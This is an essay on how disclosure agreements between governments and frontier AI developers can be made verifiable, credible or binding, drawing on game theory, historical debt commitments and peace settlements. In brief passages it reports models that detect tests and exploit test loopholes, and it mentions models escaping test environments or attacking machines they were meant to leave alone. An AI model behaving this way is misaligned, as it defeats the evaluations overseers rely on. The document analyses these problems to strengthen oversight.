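# Verifiable and symbolic commitments in disclosure agreements between governments and AI developers

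## What a disclosure agreement promises and what can be checked

In a disclosure agreement, an AI developer gives a government information about its models, or access to them. The agreement may be a signed memorandum, a public pledge, or a voluntary government review programme. It covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering biology questions and drafting letters. Officials want to know about these models in large part because of that breadth. A company can set out to build a better programming assistant and end up with a model that is also good at breaking into computer networks.

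### Why governments depend on developers

A frontier model is, physically, a very large file of numbers, the weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training. Nobody can yet read a model's abilities off those numbers in any reliable way. People find out what a model can do by running it, and before release only the developer can run it or let others do so. After release outsiders can usually try the product, but they get it with the company's safeguards on, so they learn what the product will agree to do and much less about what the model underneath could do. (Some developers publish the weights themselves. That solves most of the access problem, though only once the model is out in the world.)

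*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a paper about legal disputes, lists what developers have, besides the model, that the other side lacks: training data, records of design decisions, logs of how people use the system, computing power for large tests, and in-house tools. A government is richer than most litigants and could buy the computing power, but it cannot buy the logs or internal documents such as an engineer's memo explaining why the team dropped a test.

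Timing makes this worse. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that without some view into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed, though it does not report an actual case. Officials deciding when to act also face what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Early disclosure eases the dilemma a little by giving officials some of the evidence while their decisions are still easy to change.

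### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, for example in cyberattacks or biology. Suppose a tester sets up fifty practice networks, each with a hidden file that proves a break-in worked. The tester gives the model a computer terminal, a time limit and ten attempts at each network, then counts the files it retrieves and compares the total with those of earlier models or human specialists.

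The score depends heavily on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, time and further training to draw out a model's full ability in a test. With no terminal and a single attempt, the same model might retrieve almost nothing. A success shows that the model can do the task, while a failure shows only that it did not do the task under those conditions. A government can learn little from a score unless it knows how the tester got it, because a company can get a reassuring score without lying by putting little effort into elicitation.

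Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and more often exploit loopholes in tests, so even diligent testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, also often miss important capabilities. *The Closing Window* argues that this makes it hard to infer a level of risk from a benchmark result. A disclosure agreement can give a government the evidence a developer has, but it cannot make up for what the tests missed.

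### What a developer can disclose

Most of what governments ask for falls under five headings:

- Test results, which are far more useful when the conditions of the test come with them.
- Access to the model, so that the government can run tests of its own. This can mean anything from an ordinary customer's connection to a copy of the weights.
- Training plans: that a larger model is coming, when training starts, how much hardware the company has. *The Closing Window* favours mandatory reports on hardware stockpiles, alongside reports on capabilities and incidents.
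- Incidents, such as a theft of weights, or a model that got out of its test environment.
- Safety practices: which safeguards the company uses, who decides on a release, who can stop one.

Models that a company uses only internally need separate treatment because no product launch draws attention to them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers describe these models' capabilities, how staff use them, and their safety measures and governance. It also discusses where, to whom and how often developers should report this information, details that matter a great deal when someone has to decide whether a company kept its word.

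Whichever of these a developer hands over, an official has to check both its correctness (whether what the developer declared is true) and its completeness (whether the developer declared everything it should have). A government with access to the model can check the correctness of a test result by running the test again. Completeness is harder to check because there is nothing to rerun, and an outsider can't tell an unreported incident from no incident. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question whether companies would tell the government if they found evidence that their systems were dangerous.

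### Who takes part

The developers are the companies that train frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Their main counterpart in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests frontier models by agreement with developers. NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. It also describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact within the US government for testing and joint research, which is closer to a partner's role than an inspector's.

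The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does comparable work. It also provides the secretariat for the report by Bengio and colleagues.

Evaluators independent of both governments and developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Some governments and developers rely on their findings. Their independence is limited because, before release, they can test only what a developer lets them test.

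### Three questions to put to any promise

To give two invented examples, a disclosure agreement might say "we will share safety information" or "we will give the testing body the model without safeguards 30 days before release". The second promise is clearly better, and three questions help to show how much better: is the promise specific, could an outsider see a breach, and would the developer face consequences for one?

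The promise "We will share safety information" is too vague to check. It names no recipient or date, and "safety information" could mean a full set of test logs or a brochure. A developer that sent the brochure and withheld its most alarming test result would not have broken the promise. Because no conduct clearly counts as a breach, no outsider could detect one, and nobody could attach a penalty to it. This is a symbolic concession, a promise that a party loses little by making or breaking, so even a party with no intention of keeping it would make it. The promise does give an official some standing to ask for information, and negotiators sometimes need a vague text before they can get a precise one. But a company's signature on it gives a government almost no evidence of what the company will do.

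The 30-day sentence specifies a recipient, an object, a condition and a deadline. Suppose the developer delivers the model on 1 March and launches it on 20 March. The testing body knows the delivery date and the launch date is public, so the testing body can see that the gap was only 19 days. At least on timing, this is a verifiable commitment, meaning a promise specific enough and open enough to inspection that an outsider can tell whether the developer kept it.

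The other words in the sentence are softer than they look.

The model that a developer delivers under the agreement may not be the one that goes on sale. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists giving outside testers a weaker version as one way to game an evaluation, and it raises the problem of proving that the deployed model is the one that testers evaluated. A developer could also keep training during the 30 days, without intending to deceive anyone, and launch a stronger model. One remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights that changes if any weight changes. If the code at delivery matches the code at launch, the weights are the same. The developer would still have to let someone compute the code from the weights it actually runs, and any late correction, even a harmless one, would break the match.

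"Without safeguards" has a similar problem. Some safeguards are separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs, which a developer can quickly turn off. Others are refusals trained into the model's weights. A developer could turn off the filters, leave the trained refusals in place, and claim to have complied. NIST writes that developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have "reduced or removed safeguards", and whether the safeguards are reduced or removed can determine the result of a test for dangerous abilities.

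The word "release" is also ambiguous. A company that offers a model to twenty chosen customers may or may not have released it. A company that only runs a model internally, even for a year, has not released it under any ordinary reading, so the 30-day period never starts. The company can therefore keep the commitment without showing the government its most capable model.

Better drafting fixes some of this. The text could define release to include internal use, or name the safeguards that must be removed. But a precise list doesn't oblige the developer to send anything the drafters forgot, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that developers may treat its own proposals as a maximum rather than a minimum.

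The 30-day sentence sets no penalty for missing the deadline. It does not impose a fine, delay the launch, or require anyone to announce that the deadline passed. The testing body could complain in public, and that might hurt the company. But if the agreement is unpublished, the public never knew there was a deadline, and an agency whose job includes being industry's point of contact has some reason to settle a late delivery quietly. This last point is an inference from the agency's role, not a documented case. A binding commitment, as the term is used here, is a promise whose breach brings a penalty that the promising party cannot remove on its own. A company's promise to fine itself does not qualify, because the company can waive the fine.

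### Legal force, verification and credibility

The three questions do not include whether the promise has the force of law. Most current US arrangements lack it, including the voluntary pre-release review under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed that September. The Biological Weapons Convention is a good reason to doubt that a statute or treaty would settle the matter.

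The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, legally obliges its members never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Yet it has no international verification regime or implementing organisation of its own, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024). A small unit inside the UN supports the treaty on just over 2.1 million dollars a year. In 1986, members agreed to exchange yearly reports on matters such as laboratories and disease outbreaks. A record 113 of the 189 members filed a report on their 2024 activities, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference.

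The treaty does poorly on the three questions. Its central ban applies to germs and toxins only where their kind and amount have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so whether a tank of bacteria is a breach depends on what its owner intends to do with it. One reason verification is hard, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)*, is that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make such weapons. No inspector has a standing right to visit. A member that suspects another of a breach may complain to the UN Security Council, and its complaint should include all possible evidence, which it must gather without inspections. Five countries can veto the Council's response. Tucker, in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, calls this route ineffective and notes that the treaty failed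 to prevent systematic violations by the Soviet Union, one of its three depositary governments.

Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings, accepts in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the convention lacks formal verification, but argues that biological weapons did not spread in the way many commentators had feared, and that the treaty played a major part in this. How large a part is hard to establish, since nobody can observe the same fifty years without the treaty. But the treaty could have helped without verification if the credibility of a promise depends on who makes it. A credible commitment is one that others have good reason to expect a party to keep, because keeping it is in the party's interest or breaking it is impossible. Many governments probably had little use for biological weapons, so their signatures were credible without inspectors.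 The Soviet government wanted the weapons, so its signature on the same text was not credible. Nobody could tell from the text alone which kind of signatory they were dealing with.

A commitment can also be verifiable without being legally enforceable. A developer could pledge on its website, with no contract or statute behind the pledge, to report every serious incident to the government within a week. It could then hire an outside auditor, give the auditor its internal incident logs, and let the auditor publish the findings unedited. Outsiders could then learn whether the company kept its pledge, which is more than members of the Biological Weapons Convention can reliably learn about each other's compliance. However, the company chose the auditor and can end the contract. If it can do so without consequence before an unfavorable finding is published, the pledge may not remain verifiable.

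A promise can be credible without law or verification if the developer benefits from keeping it. A developer that hopes to sell cyber-defence tools to a ministry has good reason to show that ministry how well its model finds software flaws. Officials can expect that disclosure whether or not an agreement requires it. They have no such reason to expect the same company to volunteer that the model attacked a machine it was supposed to leave alone.

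## Why some promises bind and others do not

A developer's promise can tell a government something about the company, for instance that it has little to hide, and it can also change what is worth doing for the company later. Political scientists call the first signalling and the second commitment, and Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, writes that scholars of international relations had often confused the two. A promise can do one without the other. A company may be sincere when it makes a promise and later find that keeping it would mean giving up a launch, while a company with no good intentions may still comply because a breach would ruin it.

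The main ideas here come from work on house sales, wars and royal debts, so applying them to an AI company's promises takes some care.

### What words alone can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who does not. The sender says something about the fact, the receiver acts, and the action affects both of them. Crawford and Sobel looked for equilibria, patterns of behaviour that neither side could improve on by changing its own part alone. They found that a sender whose wishes differ from the receiver's reports, in effect, only the range in which the truth lies. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in one of the proofs and repaired it. The theorem survived.)

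Suppose a model's danger can be anything from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely, and the government sets restrictions to match its best estimate of the danger. The developer knows the true figure. It also wants to avoid a disaster, but it prefers restrictions 10 points looser than the government would choose, and it considers restrictions that are too tight or too loose by the same amount equally bad. If officials believed exact reports, a developer whose model had a danger of 60 would report 50. Officials would work this out and stop relying on exact reports.

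A vaguer report can still be credible. If the developer can say only "below 70" or "above 70", officials set restrictions at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 35 or 85. A developer whose model is at exactly 70 wants restrictions of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no preference between the messages. A developer slightly below 70 does better with the low message, and one slightly above 70 does better with the high one, so both tell the truth.

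The boundary x is the point at which the developer's preferred level, x − 10, lies halfway between the two responses, x/2 and (x + 100)/2. The halfway point is x/2 + 25, so x = 70. If the developer wanted restrictions 25 points looser instead of 10, the boundary would move up to 100, the "above" message would disappear, and the developer would say the same thing whatever it knew. If it wanted them only 5 points looser, three ranges would be possible.

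Crawford and Sobel found that communication generally becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. According to *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, full honesty is possible when interests coincide, but talk is uninformative when they are directly opposed. In a paper also titled *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject two views they say economists tend to hold, that informal talk is reliably effective and that it is never credible.

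Officials should not dismiss every unproven claim a developer makes, but how much they can rely on one depends on how closely the two sides' interests match on that subject. A developer and a government both want to stop a foreign spy from stealing the weights, so a phone call about an attempted theft may be quite reliable. Their interests differ much more over a test result that would delay a launch by six months. A vague promise to "share safety information" covers both cases.

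Checkable evidence works differently from the messages modeled in *Strategic Information Transmission*. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes another family of models, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Officials then also have to interpret silence.

### What officials learn from a signature

When talk is uninformative, officials can look for an act that some developers would take and others would not. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a party's "type" as a variable that summarises its private information. The simplest case has two types: sincere developers, who intend to keep the promise, and insincere ones, who don't. Officials initially estimate the probability that a given developer is sincere at 0.5. All the numbers in this example are invented.

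Suppose a government asks 100 developers, 50 of them sincere, to sign a vague pledge. All 100 sign, since even for the insincere developers signing has no downside. The government's estimate of the probability that a signatory is sincere therefore stays at 0.5.

Next the government asks developers to let inspectors examine their test logs. Say that 90% of sincere developers accept (the rest fear for their trade secrets) and that 30% of insincere ones accept too, betting that the inspectors will miss the worst pages. That makes 45 sincere acceptances and 15 insincere ones. Of the 60 developers that accept, 45 are sincere, or 0.75. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an estimate on new evidence, gives the same answer:

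(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

Refusal is informative too. Five sincere and 35 insincere developers refuse, so the estimate for a developer that refuses falls to 5/40, or 0.125.

A symbolic concession, in this sense, is a promise that does not change the estimated probability that a developer is sincere. The size of any change depends on how much more often sincere developers would make the promise than insincere ones, not on how grand it sounds. In the inspection example, sincere developers accept three times as often. That ratio can fall without any change in the wording. Suppose developers learn that inspectors read only the logs a company selects for them, and 80% of insincere developers now accept. The estimate after an acceptance is then 0.45/0.85, or about 0.53, so officials learn almost nothing from the acceptance, even though the agreement still contains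 an inspection clause.

### How to make a signal cost something

Sincere and insincere types will behave differently if the promise burdens the insincere one more. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a state's leader can arrange this. A leader can sink costs by paying them up front, for example by mobilising troops, or tie hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader later backs down. Fearon's main example of tying hands is an audience cost, which is punishment by a domestic public that dislikes leaders who go back on their word. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying hands.

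Real acts rarely fall on only one side of this distinction. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilisation sinks money and also ties hands by raising the chance of winning if war comes. In models with only one of these effects, nobody bluffs in equilibrium. Slantchev's model has both, and bluffing becomes possible, so even in theory an expensive gesture does not guarantee sincerity.

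Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, asked whether Fearon's two mechanisms were the only ones. A signal's cost can fall now or later, and it may or may not depend on what the signaller does afterwards, which makes four combinations. The developer examples in this table are invented.

| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Does later conduct change it? | Example for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
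| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a secure room for government testers |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, keeping the promise wins some of it back | A deposit that a trustee returns after delivery |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Five years of fixed running costs for the room |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a breach triggers it | A public deadline that customers will notice |

Quek then ran experiments on how credible people find each kind of signal. For three of the four, a low-cost signal was no more convincing than a costless one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs were the exception and raised credibility even when they were low. His framework concerns states, so it is a guess that officials would judge companies the same way. If they did, a developer could gain credibility at little cost by posting a returnable deposit. This should worry officials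 a little, because a deposit that reassures them can still be far too small to stop a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake from breaking its promise.

### Giving up the power to go back

Tying one's own hands is an old idea in bargaining. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" achieves little, since the seller knows that he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Going higher would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, and he only has to show the seller the bet to make his limit credible. Schelling calls the core of such tactics a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

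He also notes that the seller can undo this commitment by finding the third person and offering a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A penalty binds someone only if the person who can waive it is hard to reach or has their own reasons not to waive it. A developer is therefore bound fairly weakly by a penalty it owes to an agency it works with every week.

A developer that signs a disclosure agreement wants to look trustworthy. Schelling treats this as the problem of making a promise, separate from the case of a house buyer who wants to look stubborn. His example is a corporation's "right" to be sued. Without this liability, a company could not borrow money, because no lender would have a way to hold it to the loan.

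In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year was up he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and demanded that his lenders renew the loan. He then stopped paying interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624 and did not repay the principal until 1628. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use this case to explain why English kings found it so hard to borrow. They argue that a ruler can make promises believable by building a record of keeping them or by accepting rules that leave no room to break them. They add that the first has very seldom happened, largely because money troubles eventually push rulers into breaking their agreements.

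After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed the consent of Parliament, which represented wealthy people, before it could change the terms of its agreements. Parliament earmarked new taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. The Bank of England, which lenders set up in 1694, managed the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's approval. Judges gained independence from the king. Government debt then rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in the 1730s. The government could borrow more, and at lower rates, probably because lenders had become more confident that it would repay them.

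It is less clear which rule was responsible. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* examines whether the settlement changed the course of politics or only recorded changes that had already happened. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, accepts that adding bodies with a veto can make a government more credible, but argues that this depends on the structure of partisan interests in a society. On this view, Parliament protected lenders because they had political allies in it.

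Stasavage's point applies well to companies. A developer could promise to change its safety policy only with the consent of an oversight board. But if the board's members want early launches as much as the chief executive does, they won't want to use their veto, and the policy will be about as binding as James's promise to repay.

### When concealment pays

The price of a breach has to be large as well as real. Let G be what a developer gains by concealing something, p the chance that someone detects the concealment, and L what the developer loses if that happens. Concealment does not pay when

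p × L > G

The developer keeps G whether or not anyone finds out. If detection would wipe out some of the gain, that belongs in L.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reporting an alarming test result would delay a launch and cost the company $200 million. If being caught concealing the result would cost $10 million in total, a company that thinks only about money would conceal it even if detection were certain. If the total loss were $1 billion instead, the break-even probability of detection would be G/L = 200/1,000, so concealment would stop paying once p exceeded 0.2.

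Omissions are harder to deter than false test scores because they are harder to detect. The chance of noticing an unreported incident might be 5%. A $1 billion loss would then count for only $50 million in the developer's calculation, and the loss would have to exceed $4 billion to outweigh the gain. Few plausible penalties are that large. Past some point, it makes more sense to work on increasing the chance of detection than the size of the loss.

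The developer will also discount L if the government might not impose the penalty. If q is the chance that the government does impose it, the condition becomes p × q × L > G. When L is $1 billion, G is $200 million and q is one half, the chance of detection, p, has to exceed 0.4. Schelling explains why q can be low. Once a threat has failed to deter, carrying it out hurts both sides and gains the threatener nothing directly, so both will look for a way to avoid it. An agency that punishes a developer may lose the access it relies on for its tests.

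Vague terms make a promise easier to escape. Schelling gives the example of the Economic Cooperation Administration, the US agency behind the Marshall Plan, which announced in 1950 that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. The plan was hard to believe because the agency had never fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A disclosure agreement that threatens "appropriate consequences" has the same defect. Schelling advises attaching the consequence to visible acts and leaving as little as possible to judgment.

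The condition is a simplification. Companies don't know p, and executives who would lose their jobs over a scandal may fear it more than its financial cost to the company would suggest. Some people are simply honest. The condition is still useful for identifying the promises that rely on honesty alone.

### When reputation is enough

A party can lose from breaking a promise even without a fine. Schelling thinks that many agreements hold only because both sides would lose future agreements worth more than the gain from cheating once. For example, a government's goodwill might be worth $80 million a year to a developer, in contracts and quick approvals, and a breach might end it for good. If the developer values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, a dollar in two years at 81 cents, and so on, the future goodwill is worth $80 million × 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or $720 million, today. With a 50% chance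 of detection, the expected loss is $360 million, which is more than the developer would gain from a breach worth $200 million.

If the same developer becomes desperate and values next year's dollar at only 50 cents, the value of the future stream falls to 80 × 0.5/(1 − 0.5), or $80 million. The expected loss then falls to $40 million, which makes concealment profitable.

North and Weingast argue that reputation failed to stop kings from defaulting because wars put their survival at risk, and a king who might not survive cares little about future loans. A developer that is running out of cash, or that expects a rival's next launch to decide the market, is in a similar position. The analogy suggests, but does not show, that reputation binds a developer less under competitive pressure, which is when officials may most want to know what it has built.

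Concern for reputation can also fail to bind a party that no longer needs the other side. North and Weingast cite research on medieval states, which mostly honoured their debts but sometimes repudiated them when a more plentiful source of money appeared. For example, Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants began operating on a larger scale. A developer with plenty of private customers might likewise decide that it no longer needs a government's goodwill.

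A breach that stays secret can't damage anyone's reputation. Schelling notes that a party can stake its reputation on a position only if both the original position and the final outcome are public. Only the two parties know about an unpublished agreement, but that may be enough to make them keep it if they deal with each other constantly.

Parties who don't expect a long relationship can sometimes create repeated dealings by dividing a commitment into small steps. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to charity if the other does will both be tempted to cheat. If they split the sum into many small payments made in turn, neither ever risks more than one payment, and each has a reason to keep going. North and Weingast see binding rules as a complement to reputation, for use when reputation is too weak. Officials can therefore rely on reputation for routine reports and reserve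 formal penalties for the disclosures that a company under pressure would most like to skip.

### Adopting a rule without following it

Companies consist of departments, and the people who sign a promise are often not the people who would have to carry it out. The analysis above leaves this out because it treats a developer as a single calculating person.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt offices, policies and procedures largely because society considers them proper. Doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves. When the official rules clash with the demands of the work, organisations tend to keep the rules formally but work differently in practice, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They make their goals vague, drop or hide data about results, and turn inspection into a ceremony. Meyer and Rowan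 write that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates. Staff and outsiders sustain the arrangement by assuming that everyone is acting in good faith.

An AI developer could publish a disclosure policy, appoint a head of safety and hold a review before each launch, yet still fail to disclose a worrying result. The launch date might be fixed months before the review, which gets two days, and the engineers who saw the result might never learn that the policy covers it. This could happen without anyone lying, even if the chief executive who signed the policy sincerely believes in it.

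This complicates the division of developers into sincere and insincere. In the inspection example, an acceptance raised the estimate of sincerity to 0.75, but a sincere developer can still fail to deliver. It also changes what an inspector should look for. The existence of a policy, committee or training course is poor evidence, since a decoupled company will have all of them. A launch that the policy delayed, or a report that reached the government despite a manager's objections, would be much better evidence.

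*Institutionalized Organizations* illustrates its theory mostly with examples from schools and hospitals, and does not measure how common decoupling is. Meyer and Rowan expect less of it where outsiders can easily judge the product, as with cars, whose faults customers and governments can find. Customers can judge an AI model's everyday usefulness quite well, but they can't easily judge whether its maker told the government everything, so disclosure seems prone to decoupling.

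### What a symbolic promise can still do

A promise that teaches officials nothing on the day of signing may still be worth having. Its price can go up afterwards.

A promise can bind through expectations. If several developers and an agency all say they will use the same incident form, each has a reason to use it because it expects the others to. Promises like this work even with no penalty for breaking them (what game theorists call "cheap talk"), because the parties' interests roughly coincide.

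The promise may also help people inside the company. Meyer and Rowan argue that displays of commitment are not empty, because people who take part in them also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage". A safety researcher who wants to send a test result to the government is in a better position if she can point to a sentence that the chief executive signed. This is the theory's most direct support for symbolic promises, but Meyer and Rowan were writing in 1977 about organisations in general, not AI companies.

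A public promise also makes a company easier to blame. A legislator who learns of a concealed incident has a stronger complaint if the company had promised to report it than if it merely should have. Schelling describes negotiators who stake a principle in public so that giving way would discredit the principle too. Similarly, a public pledge gives journalists, customers and staff something to hold against the company, and if they care enough, even a vague promise weakly ties the company's hands.

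For a promise to bind, its text has to be public, or at least known to the staff it is supposed to help. It has to be clear enough that some conduct would plainly violate it, because, as Schelling notes, a party that wants to retreat will look for a way to reinterpret what it said. A researcher has to be able to complain about a breach without losing her job. Someone outside the developer has to find out about the breach and be able to impose consequences, such as withholding a contract or proposing a law. Without these conditions, officials may be worse off than with no promise at all, since a signing ceremony can make the problem look solved and remove the pressure for anything stronger.

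Meyer and Rowan suggest that inspection violates the assumption that everyone is competent and acting in good faith. A request to inspect can therefore seem like an accusation, especially after years of friendly cooperation. A government that may want to inspect later should include the right to do so in the first agreement, even if the rest is vague, when asking for it does not imply distrust.

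## Concessions and guarantees in political transitions and peace settlements

A government that hands over power, or an armed group that hands over its weapons, gives up its means of punishing a broken promise and must then trust people who will be stronger than it is. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. It can wreck a deal that both sides want, even when both are sincere, because the side that gains strength may have much less reason to keep its promise later.

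### Why an elite might give away the vote

In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson describe a country where a rich elite rules and the poor can threaten a revolution only occasionally, mostly in a crisis. The elite can calm a crisis by redistributing income, but the poor know that the payments may stop once the danger passes. If temporary payments are not enough to prevent a revolt, the elite has to offer something that lasts, which Acemoglu and Robinson argue it can do by extending the vote.

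In *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, Acemoglu (2026) models the threat of revolution as coming and going at random. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a revolution would permanently give each poor citizen 5 units of income a year. Without a revolution, citizens have only what the elite pays them. The elite can afford at most 10 units per citizen a year, and it pays only in years when a revolution is possible. Citizens value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, so a revolution is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 units to each of them.

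Suppose the threat exists in one year out of four. A citizen who accepts the elite's payment gets 10 units now and expects an average of 2.5 in each later year:

10 + 0.9 × 2.5/(1 − 0.9) = 32.5

That is less than 50, so the citizens revolt even though the elite is paying all it can. A vote that brought them 6 units every year would be worth 60 and would prevent the revolution. If the threat existed in three years out of four, the temporary payments would be worth 77.5, and the elite could keep power without extending the vote. In this model, people can rely more on a ruler's promises when they can threaten him often. By analogy, a government probably has more leverage over a developer through a contract that comes up for renewal every year than through one burst of public anger.

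The vote works differently from a payment because it changes who will make later decisions. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) stress that political institutions regulate who will hold power in the future as well as who benefits now. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, applies the idea to economic reform, arguing that bad institutions persist because a ruler who could later withdraw a reform often can't persuade anyone that it will last. Even the vote is not a perfect guarantee. *Theory of Political Transitions* notes that Latin America has seen many military coups aimed specifically at reducing redistribution.

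### Three openings and who could close them

Rulers and their opponents sometimes negotiate a change of regime, which political scientists call a pacted transition. Each side usually guarantees something the other cannot bear to lose. For instance, the opposition might promise not to prosecute army officers in return for a free election. Linz and Stepan's *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation* notes that a pact may impose undemocratic limits for a short time around the first election, and that some power-sharing pacts shut out new groups if they last too long.

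O'Donnell, Schmitter and other scholars of the 1980s and 1990s did much to make pacts look like the best route to democracy. *Preconditions for pacted transitions from authoritarian rule* objects that researchers paid far more attention to pacts that succeeded than to the many that broke down. Poland and South Africa are both successes, so they are better evidence of how a pact can bind its parties than of how often pacts do so.

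In early 1989 Poland's Communist government negotiated with Solidarity, the banned trade union that led the opposition. They agreed in April that the opposition could compete for 161 of the 460 seats in the lower house of parliament and for all 100 seats in a new Senate. The Communists and their allies kept the other 299 lower-house seats, so the government expected to stay in charge while sharing some influence. In June Solidarity won all 161 seats and 99 of the 100 Senate seats.

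The Communist party's own share of the 299 was only 173 seats. Two small parties that had obeyed it for decades held another 103, and after the voters' verdict they changed sides. Together with Solidarity they had 264 seats, a clear majority, and in August a Solidarity adviser, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, became prime minister. The Communists had designed a limited concession, but they could not control how people voted or what their allies would do about it. (The Soviet Union, which had long stood behind the party with the threat of force, did not intervene.)

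South Africa's white minority government knew that it would lose the first election open to all, and it wanted protection in the new constitution before it gave up power. The African National Congress (ANC), which expected to win, did not want unelected negotiators to write that constitution. In 1993, negotiators agreed on an interim constitution that listed 34 principles for the final text and did not allow anyone to amend them. An elected assembly would write the final text, and a new Constitutional Court would decide whether it complied with the principles.

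The ANC won about 63% of the vote in 1994. The assembly adopted a text in May 1996, and in September the court refused to certify it. Among other faults, the judges found that it did not protect the bill of rights strongly enough against later amendment and gave the provinces substantially less power than the principles required. The assembly revised the text, and the court certified it in December. As president, the ANC's leader, Nelson Mandela, had appointed the judges, so a sceptic in 1994 had some reason to doubt their independence. The court's refusal was much better evidence of their independence than the appointment rules were. The principles bound the assembly only until certification, after which the constitution's own amendment rules applied.

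Myanmar's generals set their own terms in the 2008 constitution, which gave serving officers a quarter of the seats in parliament and required more than three quarters of the votes for any important amendment. No such amendment could therefore pass without at least one officer's vote. The commander-in-chief also chose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. From 2011, a government led by former generals freed political prisoners and relaxed censorship. The opposition, Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy, won the 2015 general election and took office.

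These changes were real, and a foreign observer could have confirmed them one by one. But the army still commanded the soldiers and police and could veto any change to its position, so it kept the ability to cancel the reforms, whether or not the generals meant them sincerely. The League won again in November 2020, and on 1 February 2021 the army, claiming election fraud, arrested the League's leaders and seized power.

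### Third-party guarantees after civil wars

The commitment problem is worse when a group must give up its weapons, because a group that disarms first may not survive a betrayal. Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, found that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with only 20% of civil wars. Both armies can return home with their weapons after a war between states, but after a civil war at least one side usually has to disarm and live under a government that includes its enemy.

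Walter's *Committing to Peace* uses data on every civil war fought between 1940 and 1992 and divides peacemaking into three decisions: whether to negotiate, whether to compromise, and whether to carry out the terms. The last step can fail even after the first two succeed. In *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, she reports that more than half of the combatants who negotiated went back to war. Walter argues that many of them wanted a deal but could not safely carry it out, whereas scholars had mostly assumed that such groups had no interest in one.

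Her remedy is for an outside power to guarantee the groups' security while they demobilise, and for the settlement to guarantee each group a share of power in the first postwar government. The 1997 article's main finding is that negotiations always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the combatants' goals, ideology or ethnicity, and usually failed when none did.

"Always" is a strong word for what must be a fairly small number of settlements. It is also unclear how much the guarantees contributed to their success. Outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that look likely to hold, in which case some of those settlements would have survived anyway. Ruling this out would require knowing how such guarantees come about, but Dwyer (2017) writes in *Window for Peace* that nobody had systematically studied the question.

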